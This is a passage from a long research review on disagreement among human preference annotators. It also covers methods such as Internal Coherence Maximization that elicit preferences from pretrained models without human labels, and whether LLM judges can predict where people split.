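To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging items from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes in four classes. Three of them then independently coded 50 more items from each dataset, allowing several causes per item. They agreed only moderately on the causes. Kappa, which required the sets of causes to match exactly, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Alpha, which gave credit for partly overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

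| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
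| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Made-up facts or other faulty output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because many items had several causes. With samples of 50 to 100 items, a figure of 20% has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 11 points, so the ranking of the smaller causes is uncertain.

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref item, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response goes through the considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. In a HelpSteer2 item, a user tells the assistant to pretend to be a database server, which can sensibly be read in two ways. One response describes itself as a robust, scalable server, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input.

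Zhang and colleagues reject the idea that the splits are simple noise, because most involved matters like these, on which people can reasonably differ. They also found that standard reward models often predict a clear winner on these items even though annotators were split. Even the "errors" class covers faults in the responses rather than mistakes by annotators. Some annotators may have missed those faults, and others may have noticed them but considered them minor.

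The coding is weaker evidence about why people voted as they did. The coders looked at items on which people had already split and searched for a plausible reason. But most pairs of AI responses differ in length or formatting, including pairs on which everyone agrees. To show that length causes disagreement, the coders would need to code unanimous items in the same way and find that length differs less often there. A plausible reason for a split also doesn't show that the people involved have lasting preferences, since the same person may choose the short answer about necklaces today and the long one next week.

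### Would the same person vote the same way again?

Only repeated votes from the same people can settle that. Suppose that person i would vote for A with probability pᵢ each time they saw an item, and that they don't remember their earlier answer. On that item,

same-person agreement − different-person agreement = 2 × Var(pᵢ)

where Var(pᵢ) is the variance of these probabilities across the population. If half the population always votes for A and the other half always votes for B, each person agrees with themselves 100% of the time and with a random other person 50% of the time. If everyone tosses a coin, both rates are 50%. Votes from new people would look the same in both cases.

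*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small, direct test of whether people repeat their own preference judgments. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A model had written one answer in each pair with access to personal information about the participant and the other without it. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called a response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

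A person who has a settled preference but votes against it one time in five would agree with themselves 68% of the time. Each of their votes would carry at most 0.28 bits about that preference, about half as much as with an error rate of one in ten. This estimate is probably too low, because the interface allowed ties and some of the 24 mismatches may have been ties on the second visit rather than reversals. With ten people and 75 comparisons, the true rate of self-agreement could plausibly be below 60% or close to 80%. The gap between strong and slight preferences is small enough to be due to chance.

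Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators also judged every item twice, but they rated the responses separately one time and chose between them the other. The choice implied by a person's ratings matched their direct choice 60% of the time, barely more than the 59% agreement between different people who chose directly. But ratings often produce ties. If only outright reversals count, people contradicted themselves on 12% of items and one another on 19%.

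Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared which items caused the most disagreement in each format. The two sets overlapped by only about 25%, and the correlation between the amounts of disagreement in the two formats was 0.2. They conclude that ambiguity depends more on the format and the annotators than on the item. If that is right, a developer can't permanently label an item "contested", because annotators might agree about it if the interface changed.

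However, two votes per item are a poor basis for such a comparison. In the earlier dataset, 46% of items are unanimous and 54% are coin flips, which is the sharpest possible division between consensus and contested items. If two fresh pairs of people voted on every item in it, only half the items that one pair disagreed on would also divide the other, and the correlation between the two pairs' disagreements would be about 0.3. Chance could therefore account for much of the weak overlap that Dsouza and Kovatchev found. But the same people voted in both formats, which should have produced more overlap than fresh pairs would.

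*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found a clearer difference between people in a related task. Annotators rated how similar two responses were and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. Each annotator's ratings were highly stable, but agreement between annotators was modest (alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity). Although the annotators were judging similarity rather than preference, the results show that people can be consistent in their own judgments and still disagree with one another.

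### Do similar prompts expose inconsistent annotators?

Most preference datasets have no repeated items, so in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. The researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then paired prompts with similar lists. The similarity cut-off was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's scores on it differed by at least 15 points.

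The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is routine rather than the fault of a few careless workers. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on questions they had never considered, or formed a view on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

The PRISM figure does not measure how consistently people treat similar content. When a participant opens a conversation, up to four models answer the same prompt and the participant rates each answer. Any two of those ratings share a prompt but concern different answers, so they should differ if one answer is better. The opening turns of the 8,011 conversations could alone supply up to about 48,000 such pairs. In their robustness checks, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM and find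 54.9% of them inconsistent. The rate hardly changes, to 54.0%, when they lower the similarity cut-off to 0.6. If it reflected people's consistency, one would expect more inconsistency between less similar prompts.

In a smaller set of 683 PRISM pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues checked these more closely and found that, although the prompts were identical, the responses were identical in only 65 pairs and came from the same model in only 44. More than half of the supposed inconsistencies were therefore ratings of different answers.

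The remaining 44 cases are better evidence. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44, mostly greetings, thanks and simple facts, gave people no plausible basis for a preference. In another 14, people could reasonably have applied different standards at different times. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54. But all 44 cases were selected because the scores differed, so they can't show how often people are inconsistent. Some of the differing scores may also have been given in the same turn, because after the opening turn PRISM displays two replies sampled from the same model, and for a message like "Hello" both could be identical.

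The 673 observations from PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of those pairs to be equivalent. In one of the other four, one prompt asks how to gain the trust of children under 12 and the other asks about teenagers aged 14 to 16. An annotator who finds the first more harmful isn't being inconsistent. Wording still had a large effect on the three equivalent pairs, where 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator scored two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

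The threshold of 15 points also affects the headline rates. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it was about one standard deviation of the shifts in people's scores. If the shifts follow a bell curve, about a third will exceed one standard deviation, whatever their typical size. A shift in scores also need not change a vote, because someone who feels stricter one day may score both responses 20 points lower.

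Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what would happen if a developer removed inconsistent annotators. For this they used another measure, comparing how widely a person's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how widely they varied within random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

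Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering annotators by consistency reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, using simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of more consistent annotators reversed 17 verdicts and panels of less consistent ones reversed 11. Small panels can change their verdict by chance when opinion is close, so a fair test would also drop a random half of the annotators and count the reversals. The difference in average ratings is harder to attribute to chance. The "inconsistent" annotators in this dataset are more permissive, so removing them changes whose values the labels represent. The study leaves open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

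### When people accept both responses

Votes can also split when nobody objects to either response. When annotators have to choose between two good answers, the label records which one they preferred but doesn't show that the other would have done just as well.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 20 people in Malaysia three responses to prompts about topics such as religion, language and work. They asked whether each response was acceptable instead of making people choose between them. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by at least two of the three judges. If a developer kept only the most accepted response to each prompt, the responses labelled C would be kept on 14 prompts, although most of the judges accepted C on 73.

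The written reasons help explain some of these cases. On a question about workplace solidarity over Gaza, all three people accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A vote between those responses might have split two to one, and a reward model trained on it would have learned that one response was worse.

The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. The participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. So the figure isn't evidence that people converged on particular responses. But these participants were often content with several answers, since they accepted more than one in 70% of their judgments. Chua and colleagues didn't collect forced choices on the same prompts,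 so nobody knows how many votes would have split. Their prompts also concerned divisive local issues, and the rate for everyday requests could be quite different.

When annotators split evenly between two responses, they may find both acceptable, in which case few people would mind which one the assistant gave. On a question about refusing a dangerous request, the same split might mean that each response is unacceptable to half the population. Asking annotators whether they would accept each response distinguishes these cases.

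### Telling the causes apart

Different kinds of extra data help tell different causes of disagreement apart. The table shows what a developer could expect to see for an item with evenly split votes.

| What lies behind the split | If more people vote | If the same people vote again later | If people write down their reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups with firm preferences | The split remains | Most people repeat their vote | The groups value different qualities |
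| No real preference | The split remains | Many people change their vote | The reasons are slight or vague |
| Different readings of the prompt | The split remains | Most people repeat their vote | The readings differ openly |
| A factual error that half the people missed | The split remains | People may miss it again | Only one side mentions the error |

Collecting more votes per item gives a better estimate of the vote share. With at least four votes per item, it also helps show whether a dataset has many contested items or a little disagreement on every item, though not why annotators disagree. Having the same annotators label the items again identifies unstable votes, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a person who misunderstands "helpful" in the same way every time will look perfectly reliable.

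Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of a $5,000 job costs only $250 more. They recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per person, which is enough to spot someone who votes at random but not to rank careful annotators. With 20 repeated items, an annotator whose true consistency rate is 70% could easily score 50% or 90%.

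Among these data sources, only written reasons can show that an annotator missed an error or read the prompt differently. Annotators for both HelpSteer preference datasets had to give a short justification with every vote. But people write their reasons while defending a choice, and may not know what swayed them. The reasons also seem more useful for diagnosis than for training. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the HelpSteer2 votes and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how well a model picks the better response. It scored 90.0 when trained to give only a verdict and 88.1 when trained to write a justification first.

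## Can a model learn what people prefer without human labels?

A language model learns from a large amount of human opinion in reviews, arguments and advice columns before annotators label any answers. If that text already shows what people like in an answer, a developer could get preferences from the model instead of paying annotators for them. This works surprisingly well for judgments that most people share, but it can fail completely even on a preference that everyone shares.

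### Written principles in place of votes

Anthropic made the best-known early attempt in 2022 with Constitutional AI, which aimed to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without paying people to compare such answers. A model first criticised and rewrote its own responses using written principles. It then compared pairs of responses, judging which better fitted a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen. Anthropic then trained a reward model to match the probabilities that the model gave to each response. This approach became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google found that people liked summaries from a model trained on AI labels about as much as those from a model trained on human labels.

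People still contributed a good deal. Anthropic's researchers wrote the principles, and annotators still supplied the votes on helpfulness.

An AI judge's verdicts can also reflect human votes it was trained on. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained one assistant on GPT-4's verdicts and another on crowdworkers' votes. People then compared each assistant's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The assistant trained on human votes won 55% of the comparisons, the one trained on GPT-4's verdicts won 50%, and the model both started from won 44%. Training on GPT-4's verdicts thus produced about half the improvement that training on human votes did, but OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 on human feedback. A stricter test would use a *pretrained model*, which has only learned to continue text.

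### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) ran this stricter test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, using a method they call Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). They reasoned that if a pretrained model already has a concept of helpfulness, labels that follow the concept should be easy to guess from one another.

ICM turns each judgment into a claim to mark true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". For a set D of claims xᵢ with provisional labels yᵢ, the *mutual predictability* is

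P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other claims and their labels)

To compute each term, the algorithm puts the other labelled claims in the prompt and measures the probability that the model gives to the remaining label. The closer P(D) is to zero, the better the model can predict each label from the others.

Marking every claim true would also make the labels predictable. ICM therefore counts logical contradictions, I(D). "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true, and neither can two solutions to a mathematics problem that end in different numbers. The full score is

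U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the balance between the two parts and usually starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 under the sensible labelling (false, true, false, true), then U = 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21. The opposite labelling is also free of contradictions, but it fits the model's concept of harmlessness badly. If each of its labels gets a probability of 0.6, U is about −102.

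Now suppose that marking all four claims true gives each label a probability of 0.95. Predictability contributes −10 and the contradictions −4, since the formula counts each clashing pair twice. The total of −14 beats the sensible labelling. With these invented numbers the penalty is too weak, and Wen and colleagues did find that maximising U alone left many contradictions. Their search therefore repairs contradictions directly. It begins with about eight claims labelled at random and repeats these steps:

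1. Pick a claim, favouring unlabelled ones with a logical link to claims that already have labels. The search can also return to a labelled claim and correct it.
2. Give the claim the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If two labels now clash, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep it with probability exp(−d / T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

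Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. When the search ends, the researchers put the labels in the model's prompt as examples or train the model on them. People supply the name of the concept and the consistency rules, but no preference labels.

### Results and replications

The table shows how accurate Meta's Llama 3.1 models were on new examples after training on labels from three sources.

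| Task | Benchmark's answers or human votes | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: is this answer to a question that invites a common misconception true? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K: is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

On the first two tasks, ICM came within about a point of training on the correct answers. On Alpaca, it beat training on human votes.

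The TruthfulQA figure is less impressive than it looks. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that the consistency rule for this benchmark came from the answer key. The rule forced all the false answers to a question to share one label, so if the model correctly labeled one of them false, it had to label the others false too.

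Shrivastava and colleagues also ran the published ICM code on Alpaca with the original settings. The labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar trouble. They had more success with a procedure that needs much less computation, in which they fed the model's own predictions back to it as examples and removed contradictions after each round. In prompting experiments, this recovered 83% to 100% of the performance gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. The pretrained models evidently had most of the knowledge that these benchmarks test, whether or not ICM is the best way to extract it.

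Their experiments also cast doubt on whether Alpaca is a good test of how much human labels add. A prompt with a single randomly labeled example scored within one percentage point of prompts with real labels, so an example seems to help mainly by showing the model what the task is. But when Shrivastava and colleagues enlarged the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on real labels improved results by roughly ten points, while most of the unsupervised methods did not improve. They did not test ICM at that size. The human labels on Alpaca therefore seem to contain information that the pretrained model lacks, although a small experiment doesn't reveal it.

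### A test that rewards consensus

The Alpaca comparison also favours a model that has learned the most common preferences. Wen and colleagues took the majority of four human votes as the correct answer on each test example, but trained their human baseline on one vote per item. An LLM judge that always picks the popular response could match the majority more often than single votes do. Labels that follow one widely shared standard could do the same, even if they contain nothing that annotators don't know.

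ICM's lead of 2.5 points is also modest, given that each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 points on 933 test examples.

It is also unclear whether ICM's 68% is close to the highest possible score or far below it. Dubois and colleagues found that one annotator agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time. Their data may well be the source of the test votes, since *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) counts four votes on 645 of the 648 pairs in AlpacaFarm's human evaluation. With 66% agreement and ties excluded, the highest possible score against a majority of four would be about 93% if people split 74 to 26 on every item, but only 71% if 32% of items were unanimous and people split evenly on the rest.

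Under either reading, the experiment doesn't measure how well ICM handles contested items. When the vote share is one half, the majority of four votes depends on chance, and a model that correctly predicted an even split would get no credit for it. ICM also outputs a single answer per item, with no record of the minority. The experiment shows that a pretrained model can recover much of a consensus, but a buyer who wants the vote share needs different evidence.

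### An assistant trained without preference votes

Wen and colleagues then trained assistants. In their first version of the experiment, ICM labelled 6,000 items from Anthropic's own preference data, and a reward model trained on those labels labelled the rest of the nearly 400,000 items. The resulting assistant, built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, won 60% of comparisons against one whose reward model was trained on human labels.

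In a revised version with the larger Claude 4 Sonnet, the two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's human labels are especially good for these reasoning tasks. In both versions, a production reward model rather than people compared the assistants, so the results show how that model rated them.

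Tests of the reward models support the same conclusion. With 5,000 training items, the Sonnet reward model trained on human labels beat the one trained on ICM's labels. The gap was clearest on two hard test sets, one of tricky chat responses and one of mathematics, where most of the reward models were close to chance and the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. When Wen and colleagues cut the human labels to 512 but still used 5,000 unlabelled items for ICM, ICM was 6% ahead.

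Human labels helped even on code, which usually either works or doesn't, so experts who check it mostly agree. The labels helped because the annotators knew something that was missing from the model's own labels. These results fit poorly with the idea that people are needed mainly where they disagree.

### Poems about the sun

The clearest evidence comes from a task that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible for ICM. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers used prompts and filters to ensure that exactly one poem in each pair mentioned the word "sun". That poem was always the correct choice. They then asked Llama 3.1 70B which poem was better, without telling it about this preference. ICM did no better than random guessing.

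One rule decides every pair of poems in this dataset, so a hundred people who shared the preference would all vote the same way. Human labels are valuable here even though people agree, because the model has no way to find the rule without a label or an instruction. In the earlier two-by-two table, the poems belong where people agree and the model's prediction is wrong. A label on one pair is also evidence about every other pair, because the same rule decides them all.

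A high score for coherence gives no warning of this failure. Labels that favour vivid images or a steady rhythm can predict one another just as well as labels that favour the sun, and the model may find them more natural. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain the success of methods like ICM by the knowledge already in the pretrained model. They show that such methods succeed when the model's prior is a good approximation to the process that produces the correct answers. Their analysis also covers the case where a few real labels are available. The learner then picks the complete labelling π that maximises

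accuracy on the N real labels − √((2L(π) + c) / 2N)

where L(π) is the number of bits needed to describe the labelling, given what the pretrained model expects, and c is a constant. Familiar rules have short descriptions and strange ones have long descriptions.

Suppose a conventional ranking of the poems takes 10 bits and the sun rule takes 30. The conventional ranking is right on half the pairs and the sun rule on all of them. Ignoring the constant, the conventional ranking still scores better with ten labels, because the penalty on the sun rule is too large. The sun rule scores better after about twenty. The bit counts are made up, but they show how a small number of labels can settle a question that no amount of unlabelled text could. Telling the model "prefer the poem that mentions the sun" might also settle it, with no labels.

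The poem experiment can't show how often real preferences are like this, since the researchers designed it to produce a failure. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested less artificial cases. One dataset contained public statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Although the prompt was to identify accurate statements, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning, a more prominent feature of the text, more closely than accuracy. The researchers used a method related to ICM that needs less compute, so ICM itself might do better.

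Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. An ideal method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the opinions, but the scores were about as extreme for both. A developer who used such scores to decide which items to send to people would miss many on which people disagree.

### Shared morals

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgments, using four pretrained models and samples from two collections of human verdicts. Norm Bank contains everyday claims, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ETHICS contains short scenarios about common sense, duty, justice and utility.

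On Norm Bank, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, about as good as training on human labels. On the common-sense part of ETHICS, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for the smaller Llama model and from 67% to 96% for a model from the French company Mistral. The usefulness part was the hardest, and accuracy rose from 52% to 60% for the Llama model and from 49% to 60% for the Mistral model. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences. This part also most resembles preference labelling, because the task is to choose the more pleasant of two situations.

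The ETHICS results can't show that models know the answers to moral questions that divide people. Several people labeled the scenarios, and the benchmark kept only those with strong agreement, such as four out of five. It therefore tests shared morality, which appears often in a pretrained model's training text.

A third experiment tested social bias with 8,094 statements about whether various groups have various human rights. Pretrained models gave the wrong answer 12% of the time, commercially trained chat models 10% and ICM 4%. The cause of the improvement is uncertain. The correct answer for a given right is the same for every group, so a method that rewards predictable labels has an advantage even if it adds no moral insight.

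### What somebody still has to say

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) told a model whose preferences to reproduce by describing a group in the prompt, such as the people of a country or the supporters of a party. ICM then labelled survey questions or pairs of responses as that group would. With these labels as examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted the most common answers in 13 countries with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% when the examples were real survey answers. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. When choosing between responses for users who wanted qualities such as brevity or empathy, the model reached 78.7% accuracy with ICM's labels and 79.2% with real ones.

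Despite these averages, ICM did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria, Russia or American political independents, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the training text represents some populations poorly. For the three countries with the lowest accuracy, they added one survey answer to each of four runs, choosing the question on which ICM was least confident. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than thirty points to 70%, while adding an answer to a random question left it at 42%. Such a large effect from one answer per run suggests that ICM's answers for Nigeria had been consistent with each other but wrong, and that one correct answer could overturn them. The experiment was small and used a single random seed, so the result may be partly due to chance. Each added answer was also the country's most common response, which takes a whole survey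 to establish.

Pretraining supplies standards that people have written about often, such as arithmetic, common courtesy and the general idea of a helpful answer. It can also supply the typical opinions of a well-documented group, once someone names the group. The forum post that introduced ICM, also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, acknowledges that people still need to provide a task description or a constitution, because the method gives them only limited control over the resulting model.

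People have to supply information about private tastes, a company's own rules and the views of those who seldom appear in the training text. A written instruction is the easiest way to do this if the person can put the preference into words and the model follows it. The sun rule, for example, takes one sentence. Someone who always picks the shorter of two answers without noticing couldn't write an instruction to prefer shorter answers, but their votes would reveal the pattern. Checking whether the model has understood an instruction also requires votes, as the confusion of accuracy with politics shows.

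Once a model has the right standard, it may not need many human labels. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a reward model trained on one-sixteenth of the available labels plus its own confident guesses scored 84.2 on RewardBench, compared with 86.2 when trained on all the labels.

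## Can models tell where people disagree?

A model that has learned a widely shared standard can often predict which response most people will choose. But to spend a labelling budget well, a developer also needs to know where people disagree and by how much, and predicting the majority's choice isn't enough to show that.

Matching the majority, identifying contested items and predicting the vote share are separate abilities. Suppose 80% of people prefer the warm response to the nervous presenter. A model that predicts 99% is right about the majority but misses nearly all of the disagreement. One that predicts 20% is wrong about the majority but right about the size of the minority, and one that predicts 55% is right about the majority but greatly overstates the disagreement.

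Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, measured all three on five datasets, one made from the HelpSteer2 ratings. They scored majority predictions with F1, an accuracy score that penalises both misses and false alarms. They scored flagging by correlating t(1 − t), the variance of a vote, with the same quantity calculated from the model's prediction. They scored vote-share predictions by the average absolute difference between the predicted and true shares. A model can get a perfect flagging score with poor vote-share predictions. If the true shares on two items are 0.4 and 0.5 and the model predicts 0.1 and 0.2, it correctly ranks the second item as more contested, but both predictions are 30 points too low.

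How a developer asks the question affects these abilities differently. Ni and colleagues compared two methods, asking a model what percentage of annotators would choose a label and sampling ten answers and counting them. The stated percentages were better at flagging disagreement in 95% of comparisons and closer to the true shares in 92.5%, but better at identifying the majority in only 28%. A developer who picks a method by its accuracy against majority labels may therefore pick the worse one for finding disagreement.

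Ni and colleagues also warn against using reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers, to predict disagreement. On items with a large minority, these models predicted the share better than comparable chat models in only 18% of comparisons. But the researchers chose those items because the observed minority was between a third and a half of the votes. A model that answered 50% every time would never be off by more than 17 points on them, so the test favors predictions near 50% whether or not a model can tell divided items from others. On a random sample, the reasoning models predicted the share better in 62% of comparisons and were not significantly better or worse at flagging divided items.

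Adding five labelled examples to the prompt usually improved the predictions for hate speech, but it never improved the predicted shares for the preference dataset HelpSteer2.

### Texts that divide both people and models

Political scientists often classify speeches or news articles using a written set of rules called a codebook. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated 14 published tasks of this kind with 100 texts each. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, applied the codebooks without discussing the texts. Thirteen models applied the same codebooks, and 165 crowd workers each coded 20 texts from one task.

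The models disagreed more often on the texts that divided the coders. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, two randomly drawn model answers differed 7.5% of the time on texts where the coders were unanimous and 25% of the time where they split. In the other seven tasks, the rates were 8.5% and 24%. The crowd workers provide a useful check because they were not the original coders. They disagreed 14 percentage points more often on the ten texts in each task that divided the models most than on the ten that divided the models least.

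The models were less reliable as a measure of how much people disagree. In the seven tasks with lower human agreement, two coders gave different labels about 25% of the time, while two models did so only about 15% of the time.

The models' labels also only weakly indicated which side had the majority when coders disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one coder at a time and compared the models with that person. In the higher-agreement tasks, the models matched the held-out coder 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed and 66% when they disagreed. With yes-or-no labels, a held-out coder always forms a two-to-one majority when the other two disagree. The models therefore matched the majority label on split texts 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Part of that advantage may come from lopsided tasks, since fewer than 14% of the labels were positive in four of the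 14 tasks.

Clearer rules removed much of the disagreement on one task where coders had agreed poorly. The researchers wrote a new codebook with sharper definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and Krippendorff's alpha among the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The coders had written the new rules themselves and had already seen the texts, which probably helped them agree. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders, but two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

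*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on questions about court opinions, where models could answer "hard to say". Three law-trained annotators answered 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions, such as whether the reasoning relied more on a law's text or on its purpose. Each question offered two positions and "hard to say". All ten models chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three differed. However, all three could differ only if one of them chose "hard to say", so in those cases an annotator had also found the opinion unclear.

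Text coding is an easier test than preference labelling. Coders who apply a shared rule disagree mainly because the rule or the text is vague, and a model can read both. Two people comparing responses to the nervous presenter may understand both responses fully and still want different things. The item contains no information about who they are. Three students with similar training also differ less from one another than an assistant's users do.

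Vague instructions and differences in taste also need different remedies. A rule such as "prefer the shorter answer if both are correct" would make annotators agree more, but they would then be voting for the answer that fits the rule rather than the one they like. Disagreement among models is a promising way to find vague prompts and instructions, but it is less proven for finding differences in taste.

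### Why judges score badly on contested items

LLM judges match people less often on contested items, but much of the drop would occur even if models knew as much about these items as about others. If 60% of people prefer a response, no judge can match more than 60% of their votes, however much it has learned about the item. Comparing the judge with the majority of five votes raises this limit but doesn't remove it, because a small panel sometimes favors the less popular response.

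| Vote share for A | Highest possible match with one person | Highest possible match with the majority of five | Match with one person if the judge picks A as often as people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 52% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.9% | 90.5% |

The last column shows that this scoring method perversely ranks a judge whose answers reproduce the real split below one that always gives the majority's answer and hides the minority.

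Comparing a judge's accuracy with its limit, the majority's share of the votes, shows how much the judge could improve. Suppose a judge matches 88% of individual votes on items where 95% of people agree, and 58% on items where 60% agree. Its accuracy is thirty points lower on the contested items, but it is only two points below the limit on those items and seven points below on the consensus items. Knowing the majority's choice on every item would therefore improve this judge more where people agree.

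*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) has data showing both the limit and real errors. The researchers built UPHELD, a dataset in which five annotators compared a model's next turn in a conversation with a professional writer's, rating how similar the two turns were and whether the model's was reasonable. They then grouped the cases by how many annotators chose the most common label.

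| Annotators who gave the winning label | Human agreement | Yes-or-no judge | Judge with a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 47% | 75.5% | 34% |
| Three or four of five | 69% | 80% | 38% |
| All five | 100% | 93% | 63% |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of how difficult an item is. The limit explains at least some of the pattern, since a label that won with only two votes might easily lose in another panel. It explains much less in the bottom row, where all five annotators agreed. There, the yes-or-no judge still gave a different answer 7% of the time and the five-point judge 37% of the time, although a five-point judge can miss by a single step. Human labels could correct these errors, even though people hardly disagreed on the items.

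### How large is the split?

A developer could try to predict how much people disagree directly from the text. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained small neural networks to do this for comments that people had rated as offensive, hateful or toxic. Across three datasets, the correlation between predicted and actual variance in ratings was mostly between 0.3 and 0.45.

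Those correlations are modest partly because a few ratings give a poor estimate of the true variance. Suppose each person gives a yes-or-no vote and the true vote shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A perfect prediction of each item's variance would correlate at only about 0.53 with the variance of four votes and 0.78 with the variance of eleven. The offensive-language data had about four ratings per comment, and the best correlation was 0.39. The hate-speech data had about eleven, and the best was 0.45, so the networks had more room for improvement there. These limits are only a rough guide because the real ratings used three levels.

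Zhang and Çöltekin also tested whether the networks could identify comments with two opposed camps. They defined an opposition index as

2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle)

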